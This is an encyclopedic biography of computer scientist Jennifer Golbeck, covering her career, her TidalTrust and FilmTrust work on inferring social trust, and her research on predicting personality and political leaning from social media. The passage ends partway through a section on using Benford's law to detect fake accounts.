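# Jennifer Golbeck: career, research on social trust, and public work

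## Education, university posts and honours

Jennifer Golbeck is an American computer scientist and a professor at the University of Maryland's College of Information in College Park. She studies what software can infer about people from their behaviour on social networks, including how far one user should trust another and what a user's personality and political preferences are. Washington and Lee University's speaker biography, *Jennifer Golbeck*, places this work within computer science and across several of its fields, including web science, artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computing systems). She is known to a wider public through TED talks, radio and journalism. Shih (2026), writing for the University of Maryland's readers in *Want to ‘Think Like a Dog?’ Try This UMD Prof’s New Book*, describes her as a national expert on social media,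 digital privacy and AI.

### Chicago and the Maryland doctorate

Golbeck studied at the University of Chicago from 1995 to 1999 and earned two bachelor's degrees, in economics and computer science. She stayed for a master's in computer science, which she finished in 2001 while working as a lecturer in the department. These dates come from her CV (Golbeck, 2023), which she certified as accurate in May 2023 and which is the fullest record of her career up to then.

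Her master's thesis, *Genetic Algorithms for Strategic Optimization*, was on a computing method modelled on evolution. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions, then builds the next generation by combining and randomly altering the best ones. A 2002 conference paper, *Evolving Strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, was on a similar subject. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both are worse off if they betray each other than if they cooperate. Her doctorate also dealt with whether one party can count on another, but it used quite different methods.

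She moved to Maryland in August 2001 and received her PhD in computer science in May 2005. James Hendler supervised her dissertation on computing trust in web-based social networks. During those years she also taught part-time at George Washington, Georgetown and George Mason universities.

Much of her work in this period belonged to the Semantic Web, a plan to publish data on the web in a form that programs can read and combine, alongside pages for people. An ordinary web page might include the sentence "Alice works in Baltimore." A Semantic Web version labels Alice as a person, Baltimore as a place and the link between them as a place of work, so that software can combine this fact with facts from other sites. The labels have to come from shared vocabularies. Golbeck worked with colleagues on one for medicine, the National Cancer Institute's thesaurus, and in 2004 she sat on a Semantic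 Web working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards.

The important vocabulary for her own research was FOAF ("Friend of a Friend"), which describes people and whom they know. Anyone can put a FOAF file on a website, listing their name, email address and acquaintances. A program can follow the links between these files to assemble a social network that no single company owns. Recommender systems, software that predicts how much a user will like an item such as a film, can use such a network to give more weight to the opinions of people the user trusts than to those of strangers.

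Addison-Wesley published her first book, *Art Theory for Web Design*, in 2005, the year she received her doctorate. Unlike the rest of her early work, it is about how web pages look rather than the networks behind them.

After her PhD, Golbeck was a faculty research associate at the University of Maryland's Institute for Advanced Computer Studies from June 2005 to August 2007. For the first part of that time she was also research director of the university's Joint Institute for Knowledge Discovery.

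Some biographies add further degrees. CUNA Councils' *Dr. Jennifer Golbeck*, a speaker's page from a credit-union body, lists psychology among her subjects and Harvard among her universities, without a date or degree level. Other accounts specify a master's in psychology from Harvard and another in AI ethics and society from the University of Cambridge. Her 2023 CV lists neither degree. She may have completed them later, but without a date or a record from either university, both are less certain than her Chicago and Maryland degrees, and the Cambridge degree is the least certain.

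### A computer scientist in an information school

In August 2007 Golbeck joined Maryland's College of Information Studies as an assistant professor. She became an associate professor in August 2013 and a full professor in August 2018. Her university homepage, *Dr. Jennifer Golbeck*, also lists affiliate professorships in computer science and journalism.

Colleges like this one are called iSchools, or information schools. They study how people find, share and use information, and design technology for it. Many began by training librarians, as Maryland's did. According to the University of Maryland Senate's *Rename the College of Information Studies to the College of Information* (2024), the university opened a School of Library and Information Services in 1965 because the Washington area had no library school at a public university. The school dropped "library" from its name in 2001, when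 its research had already spread into data and policy. It joined the international association of iSchools in 2005 and hired Golbeck in 2007.

The college took its present name, College of Information, on June 1, 2024 (UMD College of Information, *News Release*, 2024). Older biographies that place Golbeck in the "College of Information Studies" or "the iSchool" refer to the same college. The college justified the change by saying that "studies" undersold its applied work and that 26 of the 53 iSchools in North America already called themselves simply "Information".

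By then the college had more than 60 faculty members, with doctorates in fields from anthropology and social psychology to electrical engineering. Golbeck's research fits there because it uses algorithms to estimate things social scientists study, such as trust and personality, from people's everyday activity online. During her early years at the college, she was co-investigator on a project led by Judith Klavans that brought the old library school and the new computing together. It used text analysis, tags and trust to improve access to museum and library images, and the federal Institute of Museum and Library Services paid nearly $1 million for it from 2008 to 2011.

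Golbeck was interim director of the PhD program at the UMD College of Information in 2017 and 2018, and from August 2018 she chaired the college's committee on appointments, promotion and tenure. The college's current profile of her, *Jennifer Golbeck*, lists her as professor and director of the Master of Professional Studies in Data Journalism, which the college launched with Maryland's journalism school in 2022. Her May 2023 CV does not include the directorship, so she probably took it on after that.

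### The two laboratories

Golbeck's larger leadership role was at the Human-Computer Interaction Lab (HCIL), which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman founded in 1983. Robinson (2023), in *Game Changers*, describes it as the oldest laboratory of its kind in the country. According to the University of Maryland's *Human Computer Interaction*, the Institute for Advanced Computer Studies and the information college run the lab jointly, and its members come from computer science, psychology and other departments. Golbeck had worked for both parent bodies before she took the role.

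She dates her time as co-director from spring 2009 to spring 2011 and her time as director from then until spring 2014. The list of former directors from the UMD Human-Computer Interaction Lab agrees on 2011 to 2014, but it has only Allison Druin for the years 2006 to 2011, so the co-directorship rests on Golbeck's own CV. The lab's timeline also credits Druin and Golbeck with forming Maryland's master's degree in human-computer interaction, which Golbeck directed from 2012 to 2014. (The timeline puts the degree under 2012; the university senate's history of the college has it starting in 2011.)

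Several biographies call Golbeck the director of the Social Intelligence Lab, including Maryland Applied Graduate Engineering's *Golbeck, Jennifer*, which dates from her years as an associate professor, and USA Science Festival's *Dr. Jennifer Golbeck*. Both say she studies social media to predict users' attributes and improve how people deal with information online. The festival's page adds work on privacy and security. Neither describes projects, staff or a budget belonging to the lab itself, so the name seems to refer to her own research group.

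Golbeck most likely began using the name "Social Intelligence Lab" around 2014 or 2015, after she handed over the HCIL, though the date has to be inferred. Coursera's *Dr. Jennifer Golbeck*, written while she was running the HCIL, does not mention a Social Intelligence Lab. The UMD Human-Computer Interaction Lab's *Jen Golbeck Receives Research Communicator Impact Award* (2015), from November of that year, calls her the director of the Social Intelligence Lab.

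It is equally unclear when the lab ended. Maryland Today's *How AI Empowers Companies to Keep Tabs on You* still gives her the title in an undated article about a TEDxYouth talk. Her CV lists only one such talk, in February 2020, so the article probably dates from that year or a little later. It is the last mention found of the lab. The college's current profile and her 2023 CV both leave the lab out. The CV's omission is stronger evidence, because the CV covers the years when the lab was active and includes even a term as secretary of the college assembly. This suggests that the lab was an informal group that never had the standing of a unit like the HCIL, and there is no sign that it still operates under that name. Golbeck continues her research, and the profile lists her as open to new PhD students. A different Social Intelligence Lab, directed by Sanorita Dey at UMBC, the university's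 sister campus in Baltimore County, is unrelated.

### Honours and conference posts

Golbeck received two early honours for promising young researchers. In May 2005, the month of her doctorate, she became a Young Investigator of DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, through its information processing office. A year later the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* put her on "Ten to Watch", its list of young AI researchers.

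Golbeck won best-paper awards in 2009 and 2011. The 2009 award, from the International Semantic Web Conference, which accepted about a fifth of submissions that year, went to a paper she wrote with Ugur Kuter on combining web services in social settings. Web services are programs that other programs can call over the internet, and combining them means chaining several together to do a job that none does alone. The 2011 award, from the IEEE Conference on Social Computing, went to a paper she wrote with Thomas DuBois and Aravind Srinivasan on a fast approximate way to divide a network into clusters. Her much better-known paper on predicting personality from Twitter appeared at the same conference but did not win the award.

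In 2018 she became a Distinguished Member of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing. This membership grade recognises a career, and ACM limits it to a tenth of its members worldwide. Candidates need significant achievements in computing, at least 15 years of professional experience and five years of continuous membership. The UMD College of Information's *UMD iSchool Faculty Members Named 2018 ACM Distinguished Members* (2018) reports that ACM chose 49 people that year. AIwire (2018) printed the full list, which places Golbeck under scientific contributions to computing.

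Her posts at RecSys, the ACM's conference on recommender systems, show her standing in that field. She gave a tutorial there in 2009 on using social trust to make recommendations, and served on the senior program committee from 2010 to 2018. In 2015 she was program co-chair, jointly in charge of choosing the papers, and in 2022 she co-chaired the whole conference.

### Research funding

In her 2023 CV, Golbeck reports that she helped bring $10.9 million in research money to Maryland from 18 awards, and that her own share was $3.7 million. These totals are probably out of date, because the list that follows them has 20 awards and the university's part of those comes to more than $13 million.

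About three-fifths of the money for Golbeck's own work came from military and intelligence agencies, according to the shares she lists for each award. The largest item was $1.2 million between 2009 and 2014, Maryland's portion of a $157 million network science center that the Army Research Office funded. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images, provided $750,000 for a project on "behavior network diagrams", of which Golbeck's share was $500,000. The National Security Agency supported her through a security research program and a data science award. The Office of Naval Research, DARPA and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, provided smaller sums.

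These sponsors were probably interested in Golbeck's work because intelligence agencies can use methods for judging whom to believe in a network or inferring a stranger's character from public posts. She spoke about inferring trust at the National Security Agency in 2005, and about predicting personality from social media to an FBI counterintelligence unit in 2011.

Golbeck's civilian funding was more varied. The National Science Foundation paid for research on biodiversity data, strategy games, political grievance and, from 2015, the automatic detection of online harassment. Samsung gave $100,000 for work on filtering email by trust, and the National Endowment for the Humanities gave a small grant for visualising archives.

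Defence funding has continued since. Golbeck's CV lists a $990,000 application, still pending in May 2023, to the Defense Department's Minerva program, which supports social science relevant to national security. UMD Right Now's *Jennifer Golbeck*, the university's page for journalists seeking experts, describes the project as under way, with Mark Austin in charge and Golbeck as co-investigator. It studies how systems interact in organisations spread over many places.

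## Estimating trust between strangers: the doctoral research

People often decide how far to trust a stranger by asking someone who knows the person. For her doctorate in James Hendler's Semantic Web group at Maryland, Golbeck worked on programming a computer to make a similar judgement. *Computing and Applying Trust in Web-based Social Networks* (Golbeck, 2005) presented methods for estimating how much one member of an online network should trust another whom they have never rated.

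### From digital signatures to social trust

When Golbeck began, most Semantic Web research on trust dealt with authentication. A digital signature lets a reader check who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since. That matters when programs gather facts from many sites, but a valid signature does not show that a statement is true. In 2003 Golbeck, Parsia and Hendler turned to trust in the everyday sense, or how much weight to give what a person says, in *Trust Networks on the Semantic Web*.

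They extended FOAF so that people could rate the acquaintances they listed, from 1 (absolute distrust) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (absolute trust). A rating could be general or apply to one subject. Every link in the resulting network has a direction and a strength. If Alice has never rated Chuck, but a chain of ratings leads from her to him, a program can try to estimate the rating she would give him.

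Their first method estimated Alice's trust in Chuck with a weighted average over all of her neighbours who had some route to him, and capped the result so that Chuck could not get more trust than the people in between. TrustBot, a chat program, used this method to answer questions about any two people in the network. Golbeck and colleagues considered the average too simple and expected real applications to need something better.

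### What a trust rating means

Golbeck defined trust in a person as committing oneself to an action in the belief that the person's future actions will lead to a good outcome. Belief without that commitment is not trust, so someone who thinks a friend has good taste in films but would never watch one on that friend's advice does not trust the friend about films. Golbeck published the definition in *Computing with Trust* (2006). The fullest reasoning for it is in *A Definition of Trust for Computing with Social Networks*, an unsigned draft whose wording and funders match those of her papers.

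The draft takes its two components of trust, belief and commitment, from social science. The psychologist Morton Deutsch described trust as choosing an uncertain path whose outcome depends on someone else, where the possible loss is greater than the possible gain. Golbeck's version drops the condition about losses, so the stakes can be as low as the time it takes to read an email. The draft also considers an earlier computational model by Stephen Marsh, but that model requires a history of how two parties have behaved towards each other, and a social network usually has just one number for each pair.

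Four properties of trust matter for the calculation. The first is that trust passes from person to person, though imperfectly. Alice may hire a plumber because Bob recommends him, but trusting Bob does not guarantee that she will trust the plumber. The draft acknowledges that trusting Bob's opinion of plumbers also differs from trusting his opinion of who else can judge them. Golbeck used one rating for both, partly because few users would fill in two. The draft also argues that if Alice trusts Bob to give her good information, she can expect him to be careful about whom he asks. This argument is reasonable for opinions about films, where the rating is already about someone's judgement, but weaker for practical skills, since an excellent plumber may be a poor judge of other people's opinions.

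If several acquaintances know Chuck, Alice can also combine their opinions on whether to trust him. Each opinion gives her more evidence, but the definition does not specify how she should weigh them.

The other two properties are that trust is personal and need not be mutual. Two salespeople bidding for the same contract want opposite things from the manager who awards it, so no single trust score for that manager could suit both. Golbeck's algorithms therefore calculate trust from one user's point of view. As for mutuality, employees typically report more trust in their supervisors than the supervisors report in them. However, *STAR*, a 2016 paper that Golbeck co-wrote with Gao, Miao and colleagues, found partial reciprocity on the product-review site Epinions, where trust in one direction tended to go with trust in the other.

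### TidalTrust

The dissertation has separate algorithms for yes-or-no ratings and for graded ones. With yes-or-no ratings, the estimate is in effect a vote among the people Alice trusts, which can be more reliable than any one voter. If three friends are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 78% of the time. Golbeck and Hendler published this part of the work as a journal article, *Inferring binary trust relationships in Web-based social networks* (2006), which her CV lists under another title.

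TidalTrust is the algorithm for graded ratings. Golbeck had found that short chains of ratings gave smaller errors than long ones, and that highly trusted neighbours gave better information than less trusted ones. TidalTrust uses both findings:

1. It searches outward from Alice one step at a time until it reaches people who have rated Chuck. It keeps all the chains of that shortest length and ignores longer ones.
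2. It finds the strength of each chain, which is the lowest rating along it, leaving out the final rating of Chuck. The strength of the strongest chain becomes the minimum rating for the rest of the calculation.
3. It passes the ratings of Chuck back along the chains. Each person on the way takes an average of what their neighbours report, counting only neighbours whom they rate at or above the minimum and giving more weight to those they trust more.

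For a user s and a stranger p, the estimate is

t(s, p) = ( Σ t(s, j) × t(j, p) ) / ( Σ t(s, j) )

where t(s, j) is the user's rating of neighbour j, t(j, p) is that neighbour's rating or estimate of the stranger, and both sums run over the neighbours who meet the minimum.

Suppose Alice rates Bob 8, Carol 8 and Dan 3, and they rate Chuck 9, 6 and 10 respectively. The strongest chains have a strength of 8, so the estimate excludes Dan's rating. It is (8×9 + 8×6) / (8 + 8) = 7.5, compared with a plain mean of 8.3 for all three ratings. Including Dan's rating with a weight of 3 would have given 7.9.

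The weights make no difference in this example because Bob and Carol have the same rating. This is always true when the stranger is two steps away, since only the neighbours tied for the highest rating meet the minimum. On longer chains, the lowest rating may come after the first step, and then the weights matter. If Alice rates Bob 9 and Carol 7, and each of them knows Chuck only through a friend they rate 7, both chains have a strength of 7. If Bob's friend rates Chuck 8 and Carol's friend rates him 4, the estimate is (9×8 + 7×4) / 16 = 6.25, slightly closer to the rating from Bob's friend.

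The formula has a weakness when there is only one chain, because Alice's rating of the person in the middle cancels out. If she rates Bob 2, Bob rates Chuck 10 and nobody else knows Chuck, the estimate is 10. The cap in the 2003 method would have prevented this. The formula also doesn't reduce trust with distance, although trust should fade along a chain according to the draft on the definition. TidalTrust accounts for distance only by giving priority to short chains. Even so, its estimates were accurate to within about 10% on two real networks.

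### FilmTrust and TrustMail

Golbeck tested these ideas on FilmTrust, a website she launched in 2004. Members rated films from half a star to four stars, wrote reviews and listed friends. They also rated how much they trusted each friend about films, from 0 to 10. The site suggested they consider how likely they would be to want to see a film the friend had rented. Only the person who gave a trust rating could see it, because people may avoid giving honest low scores if their friends can read them.

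Each film's page showed its average rating and a personal "Recommended Rating". To calculate the second, FilmTrust looked for the nearest people in the user's network who had rated the film, used TidalTrust to estimate the user's trust in each, and kept those with the highest value. It then averaged their star ratings, weighted by trust, and rounded to the nearest half star.

In *Semantic Web Interaction through Trust Network Recommender Systems*, Golbeck illustrates the weighting with a user who trusts one friend at 9 and another at 3. The first gives *Jaws* four stars and the second gives it two. The weighted average is (9×4 + 3×2) / 12 = 3.5, while the plain average is 3. The example leaves out the selection step. Under the rule as she states it, only the more trusted friend would count, so the prediction would be 4.

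In *Generating Predictive Movie Recommendations from Trust in Social Networks* (2006), Golbeck compared the predictions with ratings that members had already given. FilmTrust then had just over 500 members, who had entered about 11,250 ratings and reviews of 1,250 films. About 150 members had no friends on the site, so the test used the remaining 350 or so and covered 1,152 films. For each rating, Golbeck measured the error of three predictions: the trust-based one, the film's average rating, and one from a standard form of collaborative filtering, which relies on people with similar past ratings whether or not the user knows them.

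Overall, neither the trust-based prediction nor collaborative filtering was more accurate than the average rating. The trust-based prediction did better only when a member's own rating differed from the average. It beat the average when that difference was at least half a star, and also beat collaborative filtering when it was at least one star. Each time Golbeck raised the minimum difference by half a star, the error of the average grew by about half a star, while the trust-based error grew by less than a tenth of a star. One member gave *A Clockwork Orange* half a star, exactly as the trust-based method predicted, when the film's average was three.

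When a user's rating was close to the average, the average was already a good prediction, so there was little room for improvement. Many ratings were close to the average, probably because FilmTrust asked new members to rate any films they had seen from the American Film Institute's top 50, and most people rated those highly. Collaborative filtering bases its predictions on people who agree overall. Most FilmTrust members agreed with the majority, so those predictions also stayed close to the average.

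Golbeck suspected that trust also reflects agreement about the films people love or hate. Two friends who both hated *The Lord of the Rings* may trust each other's taste even if they differ about many films that neither cares much about. She found support for this in later work, where trust depended on the largest single disagreement between two people and on whether they agreed about films that one of them had rated very high or very low.

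The result is useful but narrow. If the trust-based prediction was better for people who disagreed with the average but no better overall, it was presumably worse for people who agreed with the average. People don't know which group they will be in until they see a film, so it is hard to say which of the site's two figures they should follow. Golbeck also compared her method with only one basic form of collaborative filtering, and she said stronger versions still needed testing. She expected that combining the two approaches might do as well or better.

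FilmTrust also put reviews by the most trusted authors first. In a pilot study, nine people sorted reviews by how closely each matched their own opinion, and their order was often the same as FilmTrust's. Golbeck acknowledged that the sample was far too small to prove much.

The dissertation's other application was TrustMail, an email program that displayed a trust score beside each message and let users sort by it. Its main purpose was to help users notice messages worth reading. For example, a professor might overlook an email from an unknown student, but would see a high score if a colleague had corresponded with the student and rated them well. In *Reputation Network Analysis for Email Filtering* (2004), Golbeck and Hendler presented the scores as an addition to spam filters and other ways of sorting mail.

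### Missing links and dishonest ratings

Golbeck's method relied on chains of acquaintances, so it did not work for the nearly one-third of FilmTrust members who had no friends on the site. For members with at least one friend, she could make a prediction for 95% of user-film pairs. However, FilmTrust was small, and many of its members came from Semantic Web circles. Golbeck had no access to trust ratings from larger networks, so she could not check whether people there would behave the same way. She later filled some of the gaps by estimating trust from similar film ratings where no chain existed.

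Dishonest ratings are less of a threat to TidalTrust than to a public average. A hundred fake accounts can push up a film's average, but they cannot affect Alice's estimate unless someone on a chain from her trusts one of them. If someone does, the fake account's rating can do more harm than it would in a public average, because a lone chain passes it on unchanged.

Golbeck placed this kind of trust research in a wider setting in two books. *Trust on the World Wide Web* surveys trust in web pages and online services as well as in people. *Computing with Social Trust*, a 2009 Springer collection, includes a chapter on how to get informative feedback from raters and one by Golbeck and Ugur Kuter on how a change in trust spreads through a network.

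Kuter also worked with her on the problem of weak evidence. A middling estimate from TidalTrust might mean that several reliable people consider Chuck average, or that one barely known person made a guess. Kuter and Golbeck argued in *Using probabilistic confidence models for trust inference in web-based social networks* (2010) that many algorithms confuse trust in a person with confidence in the estimate. Their own algorithm, SUNNY (Kuter and Golbeck, 2007), estimates the two separately. It takes repeated random samples from a probability model of the network to identify the sources that deserve the most confidence, then uses only those. In their experiments, SUNNY was more accurate than TidalTrust.

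### Distrust

Distrust is harder to pass along a chain. If Alice distrusts Bob and Bob distrusts Chuck, then Chuck may be a natural ally of Alice or someone she would like even less than Bob. DuBois, Golbeck and Srinivasan dealt with this in *Predicting Trust and Distrust in Social Networks* (2011) by calculating two numbers for each pair of people.

The first number uses only positive ratings, following a method from the same three researchers' *Rigorous Probabilistic Trust-Inference with Applications to Clustering* (2009). The method gives each positive link a small chance of existing and calculates how likely it is that some path connects the pair. The second number is the distance between the pair in a simulated space where trust pulls people together like a spring and distrust pushes them apart. If one of Alice's friends trusts Chuck and another distrusts him, the first pulls him towards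 her and the second pushes him away. A classifier then uses both numbers to predict whether a link is positive or negative.

DuBois and colleagues tested the method on votes for Wikipedia administrators, friend-or-foe labels on the technology site Slashdot, and trust ratings on Epinions. They hid between 500 and 1,000 links in each network and used the classifier to predict whether each was positive or negative. It was correct for 81% of them on Wikipedia, 82% on Slashdot and 89% on Epinions, about as good as the best earlier methods. Accuracy fell slowly until they had hidden more than half of the links, so the networks must contain much repeated information.

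When the classifier predicted trust, it was right at least 93% of the time, but when it predicted distrust, it was right only 51% to 61% of the time, because distrust is rare. Suppose that 80 of 100 links express trust and 20 express distrust, and that the classifier gets 80% of each kind right. It will correctly identify 16 links as distrust, but it will also mislabel 16 trust links, so half its predictions of distrust will be wrong. A site that used these predictions to hide comments would hide many written by people the reader would have trusted. The method also ignores the direction of links, so it cannot represent one person trusting another who does not trust them back.

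In 2016, Gao and colleagues criticised the kind of averaging that TidalTrust uses. They argued that a weighted average may not reflect how people weigh trust against distrust, and that a path-based method can fail when a few links are missing. In their system, each opinion has a trust value from −1 to 1 and a certainty from 0 to 1. Both shrink along a chain, and two distrusting links in a row produce a neutral value rather than trust.

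When chains disagree, the system uses the most certain one. In one example from Gao and colleagues, three chains give trust values of 0.36, 0.12 and −0.15. The system drops the second because it is less certain than the other two, which are equally certain. It then chooses 0.36, the stronger of the two remaining opinions, whereas a plain average of all three would be 0.11. They reported an accuracy of about 95% on real data.

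### Later use

TidalTrust became a standard baseline for later researchers' algorithms. Milhomem Silva's *Infering Trust in Web-Based Social Networks*, for example, discusses it alongside a newer algorithm, T-SWEETS. Other researchers objected that methods of this type rely on ratings between neighbours and take too little account of context.

*Computing and Applying Trust in Web-based Social Networks* has had 48,169 downloads from Maryland's online repository. In March 2026, the ranking service Paper Digest placed Kuter and Golbeck's SUNNY paper ninth for influence among papers from the 2007 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. These figures reflect interest in the original publications but are only weak evidence that researchers were still developing trust-based recommendation in 2025 and 2026.

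## Predicting personal traits and studying abuse on social media

TidalTrust used only ratings that users had typed in. In about 2009, Golbeck began using data that people leave on social media for other reasons, such as status updates, friend lists and the accounts they follow, to estimate things they had never stated. If people who score high on extraversion tend to have more Facebook friends, a long friend list is weak evidence that its owner is an extravert. A program can combine many such clues into a guess about one person. The same kind of data can also help expose accounts that aren't run by ordinary people.

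### Personality from a Facebook profile

In *Predicting Personality with Social Media* (2011), Golbeck, Robles and Turner asked whether a Facebook profile could replace a personality test. They wrote a Facebook app that gave people a 45-question version of the Big Five Inventory, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The app also collected all the data from each person's profile that Facebook made available to apps.

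Of the 279 people who answered the questionnaire, 112 had written fewer than ten words in their profile text and status updates. The researchers dropped them, leaving 167 people with an average of 43 words each. Earlier studies of personality and language had used samples of well over a thousand words per person.

The researchers then turned each profile into numbers. They used a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) to measure how often people used words of various kinds, such as swear words or words about anxiety. They also recorded each person's number of friends and the share of those friends who knew each other. Some entries varied too much to use directly. Of the original 279 people, 111 listed a religion, in 82 different ways, so the researchers recorded only whether someone had listed one. For favourite books and activities, they counted the characters in the list.

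The links between single features and traits were weak. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the strongest correlation was 0.26, between conscientiousness and the use of words about social life. Extraverts had more friends (0.19), and those friends were less likely to know each other (−0.22). People with longer surnames scored higher on neuroticism (0.18). Golbeck and colleagues suggested that having their names misspelled throughout their lives might explain this, but acknowledged that the correlation could be a false positive.

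Other correlations may be false positives too. Comparing 69 basic features with five traits gives at least 345 correlations. At the usual 5% threshold, about 17 would look significant by chance, and the paper lists about 20. The link between extraversion and number of friends is more believable than most, because several earlier studies had found it.

The researchers predicted the traits with two learning algorithms, M5′Rules and Gaussian processes. They trained each on nine-tenths of the people, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until everyone had been in a test group. The average error was about 11% of the scale, or 0.44 points on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5.

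That sounds accurate, but most people score near the middle, so guessing the average for everyone also gives a small error. Golbeck and colleagues reported large improvements over a baseline without printing the baseline's error. Their figures for the spread of scores allow an estimate, if the scores roughly follow a bell curve:

| Trait | Estimated error from guessing the average | Error of M5′Rules | Correlation of M5′Rules predictions with real scores |
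|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Extraversion | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Agreeableness | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Neuroticism | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

The algorithm reduced the error by just under a fifth for the first three traits, by about an eighth for neuroticism and by almost nothing for agreeableness. Gaussian processes had similar errors, about 0.12 for every trait, but their predictions barely correlated with people's real scores (correlations of 0.05 to 0.18). An error of 11% is therefore weak evidence that a method can tell one person from another.

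The higher correlations for M5′Rules may also be misleading. Besides the 69 basic features, the researchers gave the algorithms five composite ones. Each was the weighted sum of the other features that best matched people's questionnaire scores for one trait. The researchers describe this step before the testing and do not mention repeating it without the people held back for each test. If they used everyone, the composites already contained information about the scores the algorithms were being tested on. This could have a large effect. With 69 features and 167 people, even if the features were random numbers, the best weighted sum would typically correlate at about 0.64 with the real scores, which is close to the best result in the table.

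In the same year Golbeck, Robles and Turner published the better-known Twitter study with Edmondson. The study also used LIWC, but replaced the Facebook profile fields with features such as hashtags, links and the sentiment of tweets.

### Later tests of personality prediction

Five years later, Golbeck used much more data to test Receptiviti, a commercial tool built on LIWC that produces Big Five scores from a person's writing. *Predicting Personality from Social Media Text* (Golbeck, 2016) compared the tool's scores with questionnaire results for nearly 9,000 users from four social media datasets. The average error was between 15% and 30%, higher than for other published methods. In the 2011 Facebook sample, guessing the average score for every user would have produced errors of about 11% to 17%. If the later samples had a similar spread, Receptiviti's scores were probably no more accurate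 than that guess, and often less accurate.

Golbeck found early signs that the tool might still rank groups of people correctly. For example, a tool that scores everyone 20 points too high has a large error but leaves their order unchanged. A researcher could still use it to compare two groups, but an employer could not use it to assess one applicant against a fixed standard.

Other researchers tried to improve predictions from short texts. In *25 Tweets to Know You* (2017), Arnoux, Xu and colleagues at IBM kept Gaussian processes but replaced word categories with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. They tested this on more than 1,300 Twitter users. In *Human And Computerized Personality Inferences From Digital Footprints On Twitter* (2020), Costello studied predictions from the accounts people follow as well as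 from their tweets.

The 2011 studies would be difficult to repeat today because Facebook has since stopped apps from reading a user's full friend list, and Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023. Their findings are best read as early evidence that profiles contain some information about personality. They do not establish how much a profile can reveal about any one person.

### Political leaning from the accounts people follow

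Golbeck and Derek Hansen used a simpler method for politics. People often argue about whether a news outlet is biased. In *Computing political preference among twitter followers* (2011), the two measured the politics of an outlet's audience instead. They started from the scores that Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal lobby group, gives members of Congress for their votes. The scores run from 0 to 100, with 100 the most liberal. The method has three steps:

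1. Match each member of Congress who uses Twitter with their ADA score.
2. Give every user who follows at least one of these members the average score of the members they follow.
3. Find the followers of a news outlet who received a score in this way, and average their scores.

Suppose a user follows three members of Congress with scores of 95, 85 and 30. The user's estimated score is the average, 70, which is moderately liberal. If a newspaper's only followers who also follow a member of Congress are this user and two others with estimates of 60 and 20, its audience score is the average of the three estimates, 50. Golbeck and Hansen applied the method to major news organisations and published a journal version in 2014.

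The method assumes that people mostly follow politicians they agree with. A lobbyist who follows both parties for work will look like a moderate, and so will a user who follows only centrists. UC Davis' *Most Twitter Users Don’t Follow Political Elites, Researchers Suggest* later supported the assumption, reporting that most users who follow politicians mainly follow and share information from their own side.

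A more serious limit is that Golbeck and Hansen's method cannot score people who follow no member of Congress. *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, by Magdalena Wojcieszak and colleagues, analysed 1.5 million users from 2016 to 2019 and found that the majority followed no member of Congress, president or news outlet. The method's figure for a newspaper therefore describes the more politically engaged part of the audience, which may differ from the rest.

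In *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, Barberá later developed the same idea into a statistical model. Barberá treated ideology as a hidden quantity and inferred it from which political accounts each user followed. The model does not need a lobby group's scores as a starting point, but it still depends on people following those they agree with.

Golbeck had already studied how politicians used Twitter. For *Twitter use by the U.S. Congress*, Golbeck, Grimes and Rogers (2010) read over 6,000 posts, covering every member who then used the site. They found that members mainly used it to share information, especially links to news articles about themselves and to their own blogs. This was at odds with the claims, common at the time, that Twitter would transform how people communicate.

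Members' habits may have changed soon afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Networking and Constituent Communications* (2013) found that 41% of tweets over two months of the 2011–2012 Congress took a position on an issue, more than any other type. But the two studies sorted posts into different categories, which may explain some of the difference. Golbeck returned to the subject with nine co-authors in 2018, for Twitter's tenth anniversary.

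### Consent

The people in the 2011 Facebook study chose to install an app and take a test, but the app also collected information about their friends, who had not made that choice. It checked up to 2,000 pairs of each person's friends to see whether they were friends with each other, which measured how closely connected the group was. Researchers can also apply a trained model of this kind to people who never took part. Golbeck and colleagues presented this as an advantage because websites could learn a user's personality "without the burden of tests". They suggested using that information to recommend music and to adjust advertisements so that people would be more receptive to them.

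People who take a personality test know that it measures their personality, but people who list their favourite books get no warning that the list can be used for the same purpose. Asking permission to read the list does not solve this, because the permission does not cover the conclusions that a company may draw from it.

Golbeck co-wrote *Opportunities and risks of discovering personality traits from social media* (2014) with Zhou, Nichols and colleagues, including James Pennebaker, the psychologist who developed LIWC. In 2016 she and Matthew Mauriello published a study of what users thought Facebook apps could learn about them and how much this worried them.

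Research on what people understand about apps is most relevant to data collection. If users misjudge what an app can read, their agreement is a poor basis for letting it read everything. Limiting predictions from public posts needs a separate argument, because no app has to ask permission to read them. One argument is that the methods are not very accurate. A company that uses a predicted trait to set prices or reject applicants will be wrong about many people, who can't correct a score they don't know exists. Better accuracy would reduce that harm but make the intrusion worse. Both the errors and the intrusion are stronger reasons to limit decisions about individuals than to limit research that compares large groups.

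Golbeck also taught these techniques in books. *Analyzing the Social Web* (2013) is a textbook on studying social networks, and *Introduction to Social Media Investigation* (2015) is a practical guide to finding information about people online.

### Benford's law and fake accounts

People who run fake accounts want them to pass for real ones, so Golbeck looked for a pattern that ordinary users produce without trying and fakers would not think to copy. She tried Benford's law, which accountants already used to look for fraud.

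The law describes the first digits of numbers in many naturally occurring collections, such as the areas of rivers. It gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Growth at a steady percentage rate helps explain this. An account growing this way has to double to get from 100 followers to 200, but needs to grow by only a ninth to get from 900 to 1,000, so its count starts with 1 for much longer than with 9.

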